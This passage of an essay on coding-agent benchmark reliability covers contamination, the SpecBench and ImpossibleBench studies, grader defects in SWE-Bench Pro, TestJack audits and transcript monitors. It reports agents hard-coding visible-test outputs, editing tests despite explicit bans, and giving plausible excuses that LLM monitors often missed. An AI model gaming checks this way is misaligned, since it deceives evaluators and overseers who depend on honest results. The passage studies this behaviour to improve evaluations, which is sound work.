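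Running a model offline doesn't remove answers it memorised in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores partly for this reason, and V2 has the same weakness because its public fixes are older than the models. Private tasks reduce the risk. Arjmandi collected 179 tasks from four private codebases and added 77 contest problems published at least 30 days after the tested models' latest training cutoff.

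Private tasks take a lot of work to prepare. Reviewers had to correct 51 of Arjmandi's 179 repository prompts. About 30 tasks also depended on exact internal names, which lowered success rates for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Arjmandi has not released the tasks, so outsiders can't check them for similar faults. All four codebases belong to one organisation.

### Fitting the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents fit their programs to the visible tests. It has 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately. The hidden tests combine the same features without adding requirements. The main measure is the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

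On a database task, one program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. It handled each type of query separately but failed on queries that combined types. On a compiler task, an agent stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs instead of writing a compiler. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the later program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

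Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden test scores the "reward hacking gap", after the term for raising a score without achieving its purpose. But the hidden tests may also be harder, so an incomplete program can produce a gap without exploiting the tests. Deliberate exploits were rare in the team's own classification. When the team added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agent had lacked information about those cases. However, the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap either.

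*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity with tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. The researchers changed tests from two existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results for the same input. In the main prompts, the researchers told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Any pass therefore breaks these instructions, and they call the pass rate the cheating rate.

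On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the one-off versions of short contest problems, it passed only 2.9%. The contest problems used a simpler harness without tools, which may explain part of the difference, since models generally cheated more in the more complex harness. All the models are from 2025 and have since been superseded. The rates come from tasks with no legitimate solution, so they don't show how often a model would cheat on a task it could solve.

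When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with test feedback, the models' average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their average cheating rate on the conflicting versions also rose, from 33% to 38%. Some of the gain in success may itself come from cheating, because agents could edit the tests in the original tasks too. Zhong and colleagues found cases of this when they read some of the successful transcripts.

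They also tested several remedies:

- **Stricter instructions.** On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered it only from 66% to 54%.
- **A way to stop.** When agents could end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, and it slightly lowered success on the original tasks.
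- **Read-only tests.** These prevent edits to the tests and preserve most legitimate success, but an agent can still write code that treats the tested inputs as special cases.
- **Hidden tests.** These reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered success on the original tasks, because the agents had less information for debugging.

An evaluation that measures how well a model uses test feedback has to show the model some tests, so designers have to write a second, hidden set for the final score. SpecBench has an average of 59 visible and 93 hidden tests per task.

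### Feedback that reveals too much

An observation should help the agent find its mistake without containing the answer the agent has to produce. Error messages rarely contain the answer, but a run can't measure whether the agent can rebuild an object if the observation includes a complete 3D model of it.

In 3DHarnessBench, Liu and colleagues enforced the ban on copying in software only when agents could look at the target but not measure it. Agents with full access had unrestricted tools, and only the instructions prohibited copying, so the meaning of a high score there depends partly on whether the agent obeyed. This doesn't show that any agent copied, but models in ImpossibleBench edited tests despite an explicit ban, which is a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

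A safer interface would return only approved measurements, such as the size and position of each part. But the designers would have to decide in advance which measurements an agent may need, and the benchmark would no longer test whether the agent can choose them itself. The designers could instead keep the unrestricted tools and inspect every final program for copied geometry, but this takes time and may miss less obvious cases.

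Agents can also spoil the measurement if they have access to the grading files. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, gave agents write access to the tests, so an agent could score 100% without completing any job. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for agents that try to improve published machine-learning methods. The agent can't access the final test data, and a separate evaluation agent computes the score with standard code, not code the first agent wrote. This protection also requires people to verify a reproduction of each published method before the test begins.

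### Errors in the grader

A grader can reject correct work as well as accept wrong work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro are broken. In one broken task, the instructions showed a line of text that began with one space, but the hidden tests required two. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February but has now withdrawn that recommendation. Its automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200.

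Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They count any change to a task's own files, including small corrections to grading scripts, so their figure is higher than OpenAI's. They sorted the tasks by main defect:

| Main defect | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 247 | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests check something that the instructions don't mention | 141 | Correct solutions fail |
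| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests miss part of the task | 34 | Incomplete solutions pass |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | The task becomes easier |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

Most of these defects lower scores. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours. When one of them corrected an instruction for a flagged task, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the new version from the text alone.

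V2's standard procedure also applies each patch to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there. Several solutions had passed only because of changes the agent made outside its patch, and they failed in the fresh copy. The team's comparison of harnesses didn't include this step, which probably explains the 13 runs lost to mismatched copies of Node. Six of those runs used OpenCode and seven used Pi, including five by Kimi K3. None used mini-SWE-agent. If all five Kimi K3 runs would otherwise have passed, those five crashes account for about half of the 1.5 points by which Kimi K3 did worse in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent.

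*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the opposite error, wrong solutions that pass. It covered 4,487 passing runs from five benchmarks, by models including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each run, an AI agent listed the task's requirements, looked for any that the solution might violate and wrote new tests for them. The agent kept a test only if the reference solution passed it, and a second agent rejected tests of anything the instructions did not require.

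New tests exposed violations in 1,545 (34.4%) of the runs that had passed the official tests. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. For example, one task required a program that could assign values to a list in reverse order. One solution passed the official tests but failed when the values came from the same list.

The lower figure isn't a fully corrected score, because TestJack examines only passing runs and can't restore correct solutions that a faulty grader rejected. The method also favours the reference solution, which passes every new test by construction, while a different solution by a competent programmer might fail some. A version of the audit that reuses each new test on other solutions to the same task found 72.4% of the violations for 15.4% of the cost on three of the benchmarks.

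### Reviewing transcripts and checking visual judges

Transcripts can reveal problems that the final program doesn't show, such as the model fetching an existing fix. Dan and colleagues review both transcripts and patches, since testing in a fresh environment doesn't reveal fabricated material inside the patch. Reading every transcript takes a lot of time, so evaluators often give the job to another model. In ImpossibleBench, these monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Some of the missed cases contained a plausible excuse, such as a need to support older software. The monitors were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but evaluators would have to test them on transcripts where they already know whether the model cheated.

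Models that judge images or written answers need the same kind of check. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to show that a judge is accurate, gives consistent verdicts and agrees with people. Average agreement with people isn't enough if the judge has to assess individual revisions, as the image scores in 3DCodeBench showed.

For a visual judge, people should inspect a random sample of both accepted and rejected results without seeing the judge's verdict. Even if they check 100 accepted results and find no mistakes, the judge could still be wrong about 3% of the results it accepts, because a judge with that error rate would have no mistakes in a sample of 100 about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1.5% would take about 200 checks with no mistakes. Evaluators have to repeat the checks when they change the judge or when new agents produce different kinds of images.
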